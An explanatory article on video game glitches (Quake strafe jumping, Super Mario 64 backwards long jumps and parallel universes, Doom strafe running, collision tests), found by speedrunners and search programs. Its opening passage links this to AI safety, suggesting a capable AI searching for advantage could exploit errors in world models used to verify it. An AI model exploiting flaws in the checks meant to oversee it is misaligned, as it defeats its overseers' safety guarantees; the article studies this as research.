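# Video game glitches found by speedrunners and automated testers, and what they show about simulators under search

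## Game engines, glitches and those who look for them

A glitch in a video game is behaviour that the game's code allows but its designers did not intend. In *Super Mario Bros.* (Nintendo, 1985), Mario is meant to jump only from solid ground, but a player can make him jump again in mid-air by steering him into a brick wall and pressing the jump button at the right instant. The code moves Mario first and corrects his position afterwards, so for a moment his foot is inside the wall, resting on a brick.

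Speedrunners, who compete to finish games in the least time, have searched for glitches for three decades, and since about 2019 studios and researchers have built programs that search for them too. Many of the games never change, so the record helps show how many of a fixed simulator's errors people and programs find when they search it extensively for an advantage. Nobody can express this as a percentage, because the total number of errors in a game is unknown and a list of known glitches gives only a minimum.

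Some researchers hope to prove AI systems safe by checking what they might do against a world model, a mathematical or learned description of an environment that predicts the effects of actions. Such a proof is only as reliable as the model, and a capable system searching for an advantage might find errors in the model that its builders' tests missed.

### The update loop

A game engine is the program that computes each next state of a game from the present state and the player's input. The state is everything the program keeps in memory, including positions, speeds, timers and the number of lives left. The engine runs in a loop that does not wait for input, because the game has to keep moving even when the player does nothing. *Game Loop*, a chapter of the textbook *Game Programming Patterns*, reduces the loop to three calls that process the input, update the world and draw the picture.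 Each pass through the loop is a frame, and at 60 frames a second the engine has about 16 milliseconds to complete one.

Most glitches that matter to speedrunners arise in the update. Suppose a character runs right at 300 pixels a second in a game with 60 frames a second. The character's front edge is at pixel 98, and a wall begins at pixel 100. A typical engine then does the following.

1. It reads the controller and finds that the player is holding "right".
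2. It sets the velocity. Distance is velocity times time, so 300 pixels a second comes to 300 × 1/60 = 5 pixels in this frame.
3. It moves the character. The front edge is now at 98 + 5 = 103.
4. It tests for collisions and finds that the character overlaps the wall by 3 pixels.
5. It corrects the position, putting the front edge back at 100, and sets the velocity to zero.

Between steps 3 and 5, memory holds a position that should be impossible, although the player just sees a character run up to a wall and stop. Any code that reads the position in that interval will act on it. The interval is longer in engines that spread the correction over several frames. *Game physics*, a set of lecture slides from the Swedish university KTH, warns that "the order of things really matters" and gives one safe order: input before the character update, velocities before the physics, and results read back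 only after the physics.

In *Super Mario in the Pernicious Kingdoms*, Forward, Limmer and colleagues (2024) classified 237 known glitches in four Mario games by the programming weakness behind each. They attribute the wall jump to steps that run in the wrong order. When the player presses the jump button, the game finishes checking for a block directly beneath Mario before it has dealt with his movement into the wall. This diagnosis is an informed guess, because they inferred it from the game's behavior without reading its code.

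It also depends on how the engine represents the wall. The engine tests for contact with collision geometry, a set of invisible surfaces that can differ from the drawn ones. The wall looks like one flat face, but the collision test treats it as a stack of separate bricks, each with a top that can hold Mario up. Forward and colleagues attributed 20 of their 237 glitches to badly specified boundaries, and 16 of those 20 came from *Super Mario 64* (1996), the only three-dimensional game of the four.

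### Why the same inputs give the same run

A game that starts from a fixed state and receives a fixed list of inputs should end in the same state every time. *SpeedrunBench* (Fujinuma, Kamahori and colleagues, 2026), which tests how fast agents built on large language models can finish nine games, defines a game this way. Play begins in a state s₀, the controller offers a finite set of inputs, and each input advances the game by one frame. If f is one turn of the update loop, then s₁ = f(s₀, a₁), s₂ = f(s₁, a₂) and so on, so the inputs a₁, a₂, …, aₙ determine the whole run.

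Real engines only come close to this, because some of the input to f does not come from the controller. Games from Within's *Casey and the Clearly Deterministic Contraptions*, a developer's account of making a physics puzzle game repeatable, lists random numbers, state left over from the previous run and uninitialized variables as sources of such input. The clock caused the most trouble. The game advanced its physics by the actual time since the last frame, and timer errors of less than a tenth of a millisecond were enough to make two runs of the same contraption diverge. The developer fixed this by advancing the physics in steps of exactly 1/120 of a second, regardless of how long each frame took to draw.

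Arithmetic is another source of drift. Computers round most fractional numbers, and they round again at every step. Game Programming Patterns gives the example of a bullet that crosses the screen in 50 small updates on a fast machine and 5 large ones on a slow machine, and ends up in different places on the two. Even with equal steps, results can vary with the platform or with the settings of the compiler, the tool that turns source code into machine code. GDQuest's *Deterministic simulation* says that for this reason Godot, a widely used engine, is not deterministic, and neither are most others. Old console games have much less of this trouble because their programmers knew exactly which processor the game would run on, and even the "random" numbers usually follow from the starting state and the player's inputs. Hardware faults can still change the result. Forward and colleagues mention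 a *Super Mario 64* player who got through a level thanks to what people believe was a cosmic ray flipping one bit of the console's memory, which replaying the same inputs would not reproduce.

Near-determinism makes a systematic search for glitches possible, because whoever finds the inputs that cause a glitch can use them to cause it again or share them with someone else. *We Call This Controller Skip* (Cook, Charity and colleagues, 2025) describes how *Doom* (1993) already let players save a performance as a small file containing only their inputs, which other players could load to watch the run inside the game. In *Timer and framerate*, Sanglard traces this sort of replay to constant time steps, which he calls a keystone of the engines built by *Doom*'s developer, id Software.

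A controller with six buttons allows 2⁶ = 64 combinations in each frame, so one second of play at 30 frames a second allows 64³⁰ different input sequences, or about 10⁵⁴. Many of these lead to the same state and most lead to nothing of interest, but no computer will try them all. Fujinuma and colleagues point out that to prove a run is the fastest possible, someone must either show that a certain number of frames is unavoidable or check every state the game can reach. Except in very small games, people can usually say only that nobody has found a faster run.

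### Speedruns and their rules

An exploit is a glitch or unintended strategy used deliberately to gain an advantage. Many glitches never become exploits. One of the most famous glitches of the 1980s let Mario pass through a brick wall into "World -1", an underwater level. Axios' *The Super Mario "glitch" that started it all* (2025) describes the level as impossible to complete. It repeated until the player switched off the console.

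The term "glitch" is imprecise because it depends on what designers intended, which they seldom wrote down. Forward and colleagues classified 14 of their 237 cases as "correct but surprising behavior", meaning the program probably did what its designers intended, but players listed it as a glitch anyway.

A speedrun is an attempt to finish a game, or a defined part of it, in the least time. Speedruns are divided into categories, each with its own rules. "Any%" allows any means of reaching the end, including glitches, while "100%" usually also requires the player to complete most of the optional objectives. *Super Mario 64*, in which the player is supposed to collect stars, has categories for finishing with 120, 70, 16, 1 and 0 of them. Other categories forbid a particular technique. "No Out Of Bounds" rules out leaving the area where the designers meant the player to be. Each game's community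 negotiates these rules, which steer the search for glitches because they determine what counts as an advantage. For example, a trick that skips half the stars may save a lot of time in some categories but is useless in the 120-star category.

A tool-assisted speedrun (TAS) has no live player. Its author slowly builds a list of inputs, one per frame, and a program plays them back with perfect timing. The main tool is the save state, a copy of the whole machine state that the author can return to. Returning to a save state and trying again is called a re-record, and the number of re-records roughly measures how much search went into a run. Since a TAS can contain any input at any frame, Cook and colleagues treat it as the theoretical best case for people. If a human player beat a TAS, someone could copy that player's inputs and use them as the new TAS.

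### The size of the effort

In 2025, Cook and colleagues reported that Speedrun.com, the most popular site for organising and sharing speedruns, held more than 5.4 million runs and had 2.4 million registered users. Those runs are spread over a huge number of games. *Super Mario 64* had the most, with 49,013 on 12 June 2025 according to Guinness World Records' *Most speedrun videogame*, but this was less than one per cent of the site's total.

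These figures measure enthusiasm better than search, because they leave out abandoned attempts, which must be far more numerous, and include many runs by people practising a known route. Re-record counts measure search better. TASVideos, an archive of tool-assisted runs, has reported an average of 210,886 re-records per run across 4,275 published runs. But one run of a small game called *Sprilo* has some 700 million, or about 157,000 for every frame of its 76 seconds. Without it, the average would drop to roughly 43,000.

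Top speedrunners optimise their runs down to fractions of a second. Velasco (2026), in *Super Mario Speedrunner In Full Cosplay Comes 2 Frames Shy*, reported a *Super Mario Bros.* run, livestreamed at Halloween, that was two frames (a thirtieth of a second) slower than a perfect run. "Perfect" here can only mean the fastest possible using the tricks that players know.

### Players, search programs and learning agents

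During a live run, a player has only the picture, the sound and the controller, and tries to lower their time within a category's rules. Outside live runs, the same people may hunt for glitches, which Forward and colleagues describe as taking the program apart, trying to recreate strange events that others reported, or repeating one action many times to see whether something goes wrong. They can also read code for some games, including just over 8,000 lines of assembly language for *Super Mario Bros.* and more than 600,000 lines of source code that enthusiasts have reconstructed for *Super Mario 64*. Luck also plays a part. In 2026 a player noticed that a sequel to *Super Mario Bros.* crashed in a castle level, and Time Extension's *It's A Glitch That Makes Anything Possible* (2026) describes how others then began to investigate.

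Players also try things that a programmer would not think to let a game-playing agent do. During a speedrun of *Resident Evil 7*, the runner opens the graphics menu several times to change the frame rate limit. Cook and colleagues knew of no AI agent that had ever been able to change a game's settings.

A search program tries inputs, scores the results and goes back to promising states to try again. It optimises whatever score its author chose, such as the number of frames to the goal, the distance covered or the novelty of the states it reaches. It does not need the picture if it can read the game's memory, but it does need a quick way to return to an earlier state, which can be hard to get. Cook and colleagues tried to add save states from inside PICO-8, a small engine with deliberately tight limits, but failed because code running there cannot reach the part of memory that records the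 program's current position. They turned instead to an external tool that can step a game forwards or backwards by one frame.

The engine that a search program or learning agent plays on affects which glitches it can find. Researchers often write their own copy of a game, and the copy does not reproduce the original's errors. The *Pac-Man* competitions of the 2010s ran on such a copy, so no entrant could have reached the "kill screen", the broken level at which the original becomes unplayable. Timing can also rule out errors. *Super Mario Bros.* runs at about 60 frames a second, but agents in a well-known Mario competition made decisions only 25 times a second, too seldom for a trick that depends on a single frame.

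In reinforcement learning (RL), an agent plays by trial and error and adjusts its behaviour to raise a numerical reward, which may stand for speed, score or new places reached. It usually sees either the picture or a short list of variables. Researchers choose those variables and the actions the agent can take, and limiting it to sensible moves may remove the inputs that trigger a glitch. Agents built on language models are newer, and their access to the game varies with the test. In one setting, Fujinuma and colleagues let them play from screenshots. In another, the agent sees no picture. It edits a complete list of inputs, submits it, and learns how many frames the run took to reach the goal or, if it failed, how far it got.

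Speedrunners and studio testers find different errors because they have different goals. A studio tests mainly for faults that spoil the game for its customers. Cook and colleagues note that a glitch that is very useful to a speedrunner may look harmless or trivial to a studio's testers. The reverse is surely true too, since a missing sound effect doesn't make a run any faster.

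## Movement code that lets speed build past its limit

Most action games let a character speed up over several frames, so the code that updates its velocity needs some kind of limit. *Doom*, *Quake* and *Super Mario 64* all have one, but players can exceed it. They run 41 per cent too fast in *Doom*, reach about twice the intended speed in *Quake*'s descendants, and can reach tens of thousands of times the limit in *Super Mario 64*.

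### Air acceleration in *Quake*

In *Quake* (1996), a first-person shooter by id Software, a player runs at up to 320 units a second. The code stores the player's velocity as a vector, v, whose length |v| is the speed. It uses the keys pressed and the direction of view to compute a second vector, w, which has length 1 and points where the player is trying to go. The source code calls this vector "wishdir", for wish direction. The two vectors often point in different directions. If a player is facing and flying north and presses the sidestep key, w points east or west while v points north.

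In the air the game allows only weak steering, with a limit of 30 units a second instead of 320. QWiki's *QW physics air*, a page about the online version QuakeWorld, follows the code through one frame:

1. Calculate v·w, the projection of v on w. This is the part of the velocity that points along w, and it equals |v| cos θ, where θ is the angle between the arrows.
2. Subtract v·w from 30. If the result is zero or less, leave the velocity alone.
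3. Otherwise add the result to the velocity in the direction of w, but never more than 10 × 320 × 0.014 = 44.8 units a second in one frame of 14 milliseconds.

The code compares the limit with v·w, the player's speed in the direction they are pushing, when it should limit |v|, their total speed. The two are equal when the player pushes straight ahead, so holding "forward" in mid-air at 320 adds nothing. When the player pushes at a right angle to their motion, v·w is zero, so the code adds the full 30 units, as it would for a stationary player.

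To see how much this is worth, write p for v·w. Adding 30 − p in the direction of w gives a new velocity v′ with

|v′|² = |v|² + 2p(30 − p) + (30 − p)² = |v|² + 900 − p²

The gain is largest when p = 0, so the square of the speed can grow by 900 every frame, however fast the player is going. Starting from 320 units a second, one frame gives √(102,400 + 900) ≈ 321.4. After 72 frames, or about a second of flight, the speed is √(102,400 + 72 × 900) ≈ 409. Without friction, it would pass 640, twice the running speed, in under five seconds. QWiki lists the theoretical speed after 58 seconds as 200, but its formula gives 2,000, so the 200 is probably missing a zero.

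The constants match other readings of the code. In *Quake studies*, Pitkänen (2020) found the same rule for acceleration, 10 × frame time × wished speed, in id's published source. The limit of 30 is hard-coded in *pm_shared.c*, the movement code of Valve's *Half-Life* (1998), which is based on *Quake*'s.

An oddity in step 3 also makes the error worse. The code stores the wished speed in two variables, wishspd and wishspeed. It cuts wishspd to 30 but calculates the maximum in step 3 from wishspeed, which is still 320. If step 3 used wishspd instead, the maximum would be 4.2 units per frame, and the best possible gain in squared speed would drop from 900 to about 234. A second of perfect flight would then take the player from 320 to 345 instead of 409.

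### Bunny hopping and its relatives

To keep gaining speed, a player has to keep w nearly at a right angle to v. At 320 units a second, the speed rises only while the angle is between about 85° and 94°, and each frame at the best angle turns v by about 5°. The player therefore holds a sideways key while moving the mouse smoothly in the same direction, and switches both to the other side before the path becomes a circle. As the speed rises, the gain per frame shrinks, from 1.4 units a second at 320 to 0.45 at 1,000, and the player has to turn more slowly.

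The other obstacle is friction, which acts only on the ground. As Pitkänen reads the friction function, each frame removes an amount proportional to the player's speed, or a constant amount once the player is slow enough. Players keep this loss small by jumping again the moment they land, so the technique is called bunny hopping. It is also called strafe jumping, after the gamers' word for moving sideways. According to *The code behind Quake's movement tricks explained*, a Matt's Ramblings video about the original *Quake* source, players still spend exactly one frame under ground physics between jumps. The best runners tap "forward" as they come down, because the angle that gains the most speed is smaller on the ground.

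It is smaller because the ground code has the same error with a limit of 320 instead of 30. Players exploited this before they discovered bunny hopping. In zigzagging, they run forward and quickly alternate the two sideways keys, so that w keeps switching sides of v. In wall-running, they run along a wall while strafing into it. The collision code removes the part of v that points into the wall, which keeps v parallel to the wall and the angle steady with no effort from the player. Both tricks stop increasing speed once friction removes as much as they add.

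Matt's Ramblings describes a tool-assisted run that finishes *Quake* in 9 minutes and 35 seconds, more than two minutes faster than the human record at the time. Its script imitates a joystick, so w can point in any direction while the view stays still. The script picks the best angle in every frame and alternates sides each time, so the player gains speed along an almost perfectly straight line.

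### *Half-Life* and *Quake III*

*Half-Life* keeps the air rule, including the mix-up between wishspd and wishspeed, but its settings change the numbers. KZ-Rush, a site about jumping technique in the *Half-Life* offshoot *Counter-Strike*, gives the example of a player with a running speed of 250 at 100 frames a second. One frame can add at most 10 × 250 × 0.01 = 25, which is less than 30. A player who jumps at 250 and strafes at a right angle reaches √(250² + 25²) ≈ 251.25 after one frame. The best angle is slightly under 90°, because the code still adds the full 25 when v·w is 5, and the small forward part of that push adds to the speed. At 275 units a second, the player gains speed only by strafing at an angle between 83.74° and 92.61°. At 340, the range narrows to between 84.94° and 92.11°.

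The rule for movement on the ground also lets speed exceed the limit, though by less. In KZ-Rush's example, friction first cuts a player's speed from 250 to 240. If the player is running straight ahead, the code adds 10 and the speed returns to 250. If the player has just pressed a sideways key as well, w points about 27° away from v, the projection of v onto w is only 215, and the code adds 12.5 at an angle, which brings the speed to 251.24. By turning steadily at the best rate, a player can hold about 277 on the ground.

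Shorter frames bring the simulation closer to smooth motion, but they also let the player gain excess speed faster. At 100 frames a second, the square of a *Counter-Strike* player's speed can grow by 87,500 each second, and this figure rises towards 2 × 10 × 250 × 30 = 150,000 as the frames get shorter. The error is therefore in the movement rule itself rather than in the use of steps to approximate smooth motion.

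*Quake III Arena* (1999) replaces the special limit of 30 in the air with the full running speed. To keep steering weak, it makes acceleration in the air a tenth of what it is on the ground. *Groundboosting in the code*, a wiki page for players, gives the constants as 1 in the air and 10 on the ground. With a running speed of 320 and frames of 8 milliseconds, the code can add at most 1 × 320 × 0.008 = 2.56 units per frame, and it adds the full amount as long as v·w is no more than 317.44. A player moving at 320 therefore needs to aim only 7° away from the direction of travel, and one moving at 400 about 37°. The square of the speed can grow by 320² − 317.44² ≈ 1,632 per frame, so a second in the air with perfect aim takes the player from 320 to about 554.

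In *What is Strafe Jumping?*, Lederle-Ensign and Wardrip-Fruin print the function that makes strafe jumping possible. They attribute the effect to a miscalculation of ground friction, but the function contains no friction, and its arithmetic lets speed build past the limit even if the player never touches the ground. They also trace identical code back to *Quake II* (1997) and find the same structure in *Doom 3* (2004).

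id's programmers left a correct version next to the working code but disabled it, with a comment that it "feels bad". This version subtracts v from the wished velocity, which has length 320 and direction w, and pushes the player along the difference. The new velocity then lies on the line between the old velocity and the wished one. No velocity on that line has a higher speed than the faster of its two ends, so a player moving at 320 or less can never exceed 320 by steering.

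### The backwards long jump

In *Super Mario 64*, Mario's speed is positive when he moves the way he is facing and negative when he moves backwards. The game measures speed in distance per frame and runs at 30 frames a second. A long jump is meant to carry Mario forwards over a gap, but the player can pull the stick back in mid-air until he drifts backwards, then start another long jump as he lands.

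On the TASVideos forum, Ready Steady Yeti asked how such jumps could build up speed, and MKDasher replied with the formulas. At take-off, the game multiplies Mario's speed by 1.5 and caps the result at 48, but it has no check for large negative speeds.

A backwards long jump from −16 therefore starts at −24, the next at −36, and the one after that at −54. After n jumps the speed is −16 × 1.5ⁿ, if nothing slows Mario down in between. In practice the air does slow him down. In every airborne frame, the game does the following:

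1. It moves the speed 0.35 towards zero.
2. It adds up to 1.5 in the direction in which the player holds the stick.
3. It subtracts 1 if the speed is now above 48, and adds 2 if it is below −16.

If the player holds the stick fully back at a speed well below −16, Mario gains 1.5 of backward speed and loses 2.35 on each airborne frame, a net loss of 0.85. The take-off frame counts as airborne, so Mario loses this speed even on a jump that lands at once. The table compares the ideal sequence with one in which every jump lasts a single frame.

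| Long jumps | Speed without drag | Speed with one airborne frame per jump |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −16 | −16 |
| 1 | −24 | −23 |
| 2 | −36 | −34 |
| 3 | −54 | −50 |
| 5 | −122 | −110 |
| 8 | −410 | −368 |
| 10 | −923 | −826 |
| 20 | −53,204 | −47,553 |
| 30 | −3.07 million | −2.74 million |

Drag has little effect on the speeds in the table because it subtracts a fixed amount, while each jump adds a fraction of the current speed. This also explains why a guide on TASVideos gives the gain as 45 to 50 per cent per jump. The first jump from −16 gains 45 per cent after drag, and the gain approaches 50 per cent with later jumps.

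On level ground, however, the trick does nothing, which had puzzled Ready Steady Yeti. A jump from −16 gains 8, and the air removes 0.85 per frame, so the gain is gone within ten frames. An ordinary long jump lasts longer than that, so Mario lands at about −16 again, however often he repeats it. The designers' limit works as long as each jump runs its full course. At higher speeds, the gain takes longer to remove. A jump from −100 gains 50, which would take the air 59 frames to remove, so most of the difficulty is in the first few jumps.

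Runners therefore look for places that cut the jump short. Ukikipedia, a technical wiki about the game, sorts the methods by what interrupts the jump:

- On a slope or staircase, Mario moves backwards and upwards, so the ground behind him is already at his feet when he leaves the ground in front.
- A rising platform catches up with him as soon as he takes off.
- A low ceiling stops his rise and sends him down early.
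- At the edge between two floors of slightly different height, he can snap up to one and drop back to the other, over and over.

A player can gain speed on a staircase only until the stairs end, but can keep gaining it on a platform for as long as the platform rises. According to Ukikipedia's *Backwards Long Jump*, only platforms let players reach the speeds in the millions needed for "parallel universes", distant positions that the floor and ceiling checks treat as part of the level.

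A player can normally make at most 15 jumps per second of game time, because the jump button has to be released before it is pressed again. Opening and closing the pause menu between jumps raises this to 30, because the game registers the button while Mario's movement is frozen. Even at 15 jumps per second, Mario takes little more than half a second to make the eight or nine jumps that bring him to a speed of 400, which Ukikipedia's *SBLJ* gives for a well-known skip in the castle basement.

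Every later jump multiplies Mario's starting speed, so a small difference at the start grows. If the stick takes him even slightly past −16, the game adds 2 and he ends up at around −14. Ukikipedia's *Straining* advises easing off the stick to land on −15.99, which makes him about 14 per cent faster.

Only the range of the computer's number format limits the growth. Ukikipedia's *Speed* puts the greatest negative speed at roughly −3 × 10³⁸, close to the largest magnitude that a 32-bit floating-point number can hold. The ideal sequence would reach that speed in about 210 jumps.

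Forward speed has the opposite weakness, because the game caps it strictly at 48 at take-off but doesn't limit it effectively in the air. Above 48, the air slows Mario by only 1.35 per frame while the stick adds 1.5, so he gains 0.15 per frame for as long as he stays airborne. He normally lands before this matters, but players have found spots where a wall or an enemy holds him in the air. Starting from 48, he would take about three and a half minutes to reach 1,000.

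### Turning speed into height

Enormous horizontal speed is hard to use in levels made of walls and ledges, but other parts of the code also use that speed. According to Ukikipedia's *Negative jump*, the game sets Mario's upward speed at take-off to a constant plus a quarter of his horizontal speed. The constant is 42 for a single jump and 52 for a double jump. The designers presumably wanted a running jump to go a little higher than a standing one. At a horizontal speed of 400, a single jump starts at 42 + 100 = 142. Height grows with the square of take-off speed, so Mario rises more than eleven times as high as he would from a standstill.

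Players call this a hyperjump. It would also fling Mario across the level, because he keeps 80 per cent of his horizontal speed (Ukikipedia, *Single Jump*). The player prevents this by making him dive just after take-off, according to notes on a tool-assisted run that collects all 120 stars (TASVideos, 2026). The dive caps his horizontal speed without changing his vertical speed, so he shoots almost straight up.

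Backwards long jumps produce negative speed, which reduces a jump's upward speed. At −400, the formula for a single jump gives 42 − 100 = −58, so Mario moves downwards. Single jumps go down at any speed below −168, and double jumps below −208. Runners use such jumps to drop quickly, although a cap on falling speed limits the effect to one frame. The 120-star run uses one to enter a level without first draining the moat above it.

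To go up, runners have to turn negative speed into positive speed. They can do this with trees, poles or water, or by interrupting Mario's wall-bounce animation before the game removes his speed, but they then have less control over his direction. Without these conversions, the backwards long jump would be much less useful, because the speed it builds is negative and can't be used for climbing.

### Adding one direction at a time in *Doom*

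*Doom* has a simpler error. The game runs at 35 frames a second, and in each frame it adds a thrust to the player's speed, then multiplies the speed by 0.90625 to represent friction, which removes 9.375 per cent of it. The player stops accelerating when friction removes as much speed as the thrust adds. Linguica (2016) calculates the top speeds in *The Doom Movement Bible*. Running forward adds 1.5625 units per frame, so the top speed is 1.5625 / 0.09375 ≈ 16.67 units per frame. Sideways movement has a weaker thrust, 1.25, and a top speed of 13.33.

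The code adds the forward and sideways thrusts separately, without checking their combined size. A player who runs forward and sideways at once, which players call strafe running, therefore moves diagonally at √(16.67² + 13.33²) ≈ 21.34 units per frame, 28 per cent faster than running straight ahead. Players can also hold a particular combination of keys to make the sideways thrust equal the forward one, which raises the speed to 16.67 × √2 ≈ 23.57 units per frame, 41 per cent faster than running straight ahead.

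The usual fix is to normalise the input by shrinking the combined arrow to the length that one key alone would give. *Physics Player*, a source file from *Doom 3*, does this by dividing by the total length of the player's input. *Quake* had already normalised w in 1996. Removing the bonus for diagonal keys did not fix the projection error, because the two errors are independent.

*Doom* also has an explicit speed limit of 30 units per frame. The game applies it before each move, but separately to east–west and north–south speed, so a player moving diagonally across the map could keep up to 30 × √2 ≈ 42.4 units per frame. Strafe running is too slow to reach the limit in any direction.

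Another trick, wall-running (unrelated to the *Quake* trick of the same name), comes from code meant to make fast movement safer. When a player is due to move more than 15 units in a frame, the game splits the move in half so that it can check a point in between for obstacles. If a wall blocks a half-move, a different function slides the player along the wall. This function runs once for each half but uses the length of the whole move each time. In Linguica's example, a player due to move 20 units slides about 19 units along the wall twice, covering nearly double the proper distance in one frame.

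The glitch works only towards the north and east. The game stores movement to the south and west as negative numbers, but it treats a move as long only if the number is greater than 15. A move of −20 doesn't meet that condition, so the game doesn't split it, and there is no second half to slide.

### Limits that hold in ordinary play

*Quake* limits a projection of the player's velocity instead of the full speed, *Super Mario 64* limits forward speed but not backward speed, and *Doom* handles forward and sideways thrust separately. Each check works in normal play. When a *Quake* player runs straight ahead, the projection equals the full speed. Long jumps in *Super Mario 64* nearly always go forwards and last their full length, and a *Doom* player who presses only "forward" has a single thrust to add. A tester who played as the designers expected could spend hours on any of these games without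 seeing the limit fail.

A cap on total speed, |v|, would have closed all three gaps, but it would also have removed movement that the designers wanted. An explosion in *Quake* can throw a player faster than anyone can run, and a general cap would prevent that. It is therefore sensible to limit only the speed that the player's own steering can add, and the version that id switched off does this correctly in about as many lines as the faulty one.

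## Passing through walls and leaving the level

The collision checks in the update loop are supposed to keep walls and locked doors solid no matter how fast a character moves. Players call it clipping when a character gets into or through something that should be solid. *Super Mario 64* is the best-documented case because players can use its reconstructed source code to trace each failure to the step where it starts.

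### The collision test in *Super Mario 64*

The game builds each level's collision geometry from triangles and sorts them by the direction they face. Every triangle has a normal, an arrow of length 1 at a right angle to its surface. According to Ukikipedia's *Surface*, a triangle is a floor if the vertical part of its normal is above 0.01, a ceiling if it is below −0.01, and a wall otherwise. The code tests the three kinds separately, so it treats what looks like one solid block as a floor on top, a ceiling underneath and walls around the sides.

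Mario's movement in each frame consists of four quarter steps. On the ground, each one goes roughly as follows, in the order that Ukikipedia's *Idle* (2023) gives:

1. The game adds a quarter of Mario's velocity to his position, which gives the place he is trying to reach.
2. It looks for walls near a lower and an upper point on his body, and pushes the intended position away from any it finds.
3. It looks for the floor at that position and for the ceiling above it.
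4. If there is no floor, or if the gap between floor and ceiling is too small for Mario, it cancels the step and leaves him where he was.
5. Otherwise it moves him to the new position and sets his height to that of the floor. If the floor is more than 100 units below him, he starts to fall instead.

The upper point in step 2 is 60 units above Mario's feet and has to stay at least 50 units from any wall. Let d be its distance from the wall, positive in front and negative behind. If d is between −50 and 50, the game moves Mario 50 − d units in the direction of the wall's normal. If he is 10 units in front of the wall, he moves 40 units and ends up 50 units in front of it. If he is 10 units behind it, he moves 60 units and ends up in the same place. This works for a character who came from the front and sank in a little, but the formula doesn't depend on which side he came from, so a wall triangle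 also pushes a character who approaches from behind through to the front.

The wall's reach ends 50 units behind it, so Mario can also cross it without triggering the test if he moves more than 100 units in one quarter step, which requires a speed above 400 units per frame. TASVideos lists star doors and some iron gates among the barriers that runners pass through at high speed.

Levels don't need a wall around their outer edge, because step 4 stops Mario from moving anywhere without a floor beneath him. Where the designers wanted him to be able to fall off, they put a floor far below that kills him when he gets near it. If an enemy or a moving object forces him into a spot with no floor at all, he dies immediately.

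Other engines similarly use several tests for solidity, which can give different results for the same object. In the shooter *Perfect Dark* (2000), according to The Elite's *Perfect Dark Collision Detection*, floor tiles set the player's height but don't affect horizontal movement. Wall tiles block the player only if they reach 30 centimetres above her feet, and her shots hit the drawn polygons.

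### Parallel universes

In *Super Mario 64*, the tests give different results because they use different number formats. The game stores Mario's position in 32-bit floating-point numbers, which can hold fractions and very large values. The floor and ceiling searches in step 3 convert the position to 16-bit integers, which run only from −32,768 to 32,767. Horizontal coordinates within a level fit easily in that range, so the conversion causes no problems there. Super Mario 64 Source's *surface_collision.h File Reference*, part of the reconstructed code's documentation, gives the level boundary as 0x2000, or 8,192 units from the centre.

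The conversion keeps only the lowest 16 bits of the number, which has the same effect as adding or subtracting 65,536 until the result is in range. If Mario is at x = 65,636, the floor search uses x = 100 and returns whatever floor the level has there. So the floors repeat every 65,536 units in both horizontal directions. Players call the copies parallel universes. Each is at most 16,384 units wide, which leaves at least 49,152 units without floor between copies.

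The walls do not repeat, because the wall test in step 2 uses the shortened position only to look up nearby walls, then measures Mario's distance from them with the full position. At x = 65,636, it looks up the walls around x = 100, which are about 65,000 units away, and ignores them. Objects such as doors and stars are missing too, because the game also tests for those with the full position, as Ukikipedia's *Parallel Universe* explains. There is no water either. Mario can stand on an invisible copy of the level's floors and walk through the places where its walls would be. A designer would consider this out of bounds, but the game's own check passes because it only looks for a floor.

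Mario can't walk to a parallel universe, because step 4 would stop him at the edge of the real floor. Every quarter step has to end over a floor, so each must cover close to a multiple of 65,536 units, and his speed per frame must be close to a multiple of 4 × 65,536 = 262,144. About 25 backwards long jumps on a rising platform are enough to reach that. Suppose he starts at x = 100 and moves in the direction of increasing x at 262,184 units per frame:

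| Quarter step | Mario's x | x in the floor search |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 65,646 | 110 |
| 2 | 131,192 | 120 |
| 3 | 196,738 | 130 |
| 4 | 262,284 | 140 |

In one frame, Mario moves four universes away and 40 units across the level. He can then return at a slightly different speed or angle and arrive on the far side of a wall he never touched. If there is no floor at the end of the second, third or fourth quarter step, the game cuts the movement short and he stays in the last universe he reached. Ukikipedia compares planning such a route to moving in five dimensions, three for Mario's position in the level and two for the universe he is in.

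The 120-star tool-assisted run of 2026 uses this to get a star in the level Rainbow Ride that players are meant to reach on a slow flying carpet. According to the notes on TASVideos, the star takes 20.90 seconds, compared with 39.43 in the run's 2012 predecessor.

On the original console, the Nintendo 64, the game crashes when it tries to convert a floating-point number beyond about ±2.1 billion (2³¹) to an integer. Mario's position seldom gets that large, but other values do. The game multiplies his speed by 16,384 to calculate how far he should lean while walking, so it can crash at a speed of about 131,000, half of what he needs to reach a parallel universe. It can also crash if the camera follows him there, but players found they could prevent this by fixing the camera in place before he leaves. The Wii and Wii U versions don't crash on these conversions.

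Height also wraps around, but the results are stranger because the game uses the shortened height to find a floor and the full height to decide what to do about it. If Mario's height is −40,000, the search uses 25,536, which is high above the level, and returns the floor beneath that point. The next check uses −40,000, which is below that floor, so the game lifts Mario onto it. Players call this an overflow jump. They trigger it with a downward jump at enormous negative speed and use it to climb while travelling between universes. A comment listed in Super Mario 64 Source's *mario_step.c File Reference* marks the line where the code mixes the two number formats. When Mario is far above the level, the same mismatch makes the search find a ceiling in the level below him, and he behaves as if he were stuck inside a ceiling wherever he goes.

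### Two pushes from one wall

A flat rectangular wall consists of at least two triangles that share an edge. In step 2, the game measures the distance from a single Mario position to every nearby triangle, works out a push for each, and adds the pushes together. If that position is exactly on the shared edge, the game can count him as inside both triangles and push him twice.

This has little effect when Mario is in front of a wall. If he is 10 units away, he moves 80 units instead of 40 and ends up 90 units from the wall. The pushes are much larger when he is behind it. If he is 40 units behind, each triangle pushes him 90 units, so he instantly moves 180. Another wall can only affect him within a band 100 units deep, so a push this large can carry him across that band. The 120-star run uses a signpost in Hazy Maze Cave to push Mario through a tunnel wall this way.

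The game could have avoided the error by measuring the distance again after each push. The first push would bring Mario to the correct distance, and the second would then be zero.

Players are very unlikely to find the double push by accident, because the wall test uses floating-point positions. Between 1,024 and 2,048 units from the centre of a level, a 32-bit floating-point number can take 8,192 values within each unit, and usually very few of them put Mario exactly on the edge. Someone making a tool-assisted run can read Mario's coordinates from memory and adjust his approach until he lands exactly on the edge.

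### Ceilings with nothing on top

A ceiling triangle in *Super Mario 64* affects the space from 160 units below it up to the next floor above. The game uses this to make large objects solid. The ceiling on the underside of a block makes the whole inside solid, up to the floor on top. If there is no floor on top, the solid part continues upwards without end.

An obvious example in the American release is in Rainbow Ride, where the designers left the top of a chimney open. Mario can slide into it and get stuck permanently because the game cancels every step he tries to take within a ceiling's reach. According to Ukikipedia, the slide in Tall, Tall Mountain has invisible barriers above two of its arches for the same reason.

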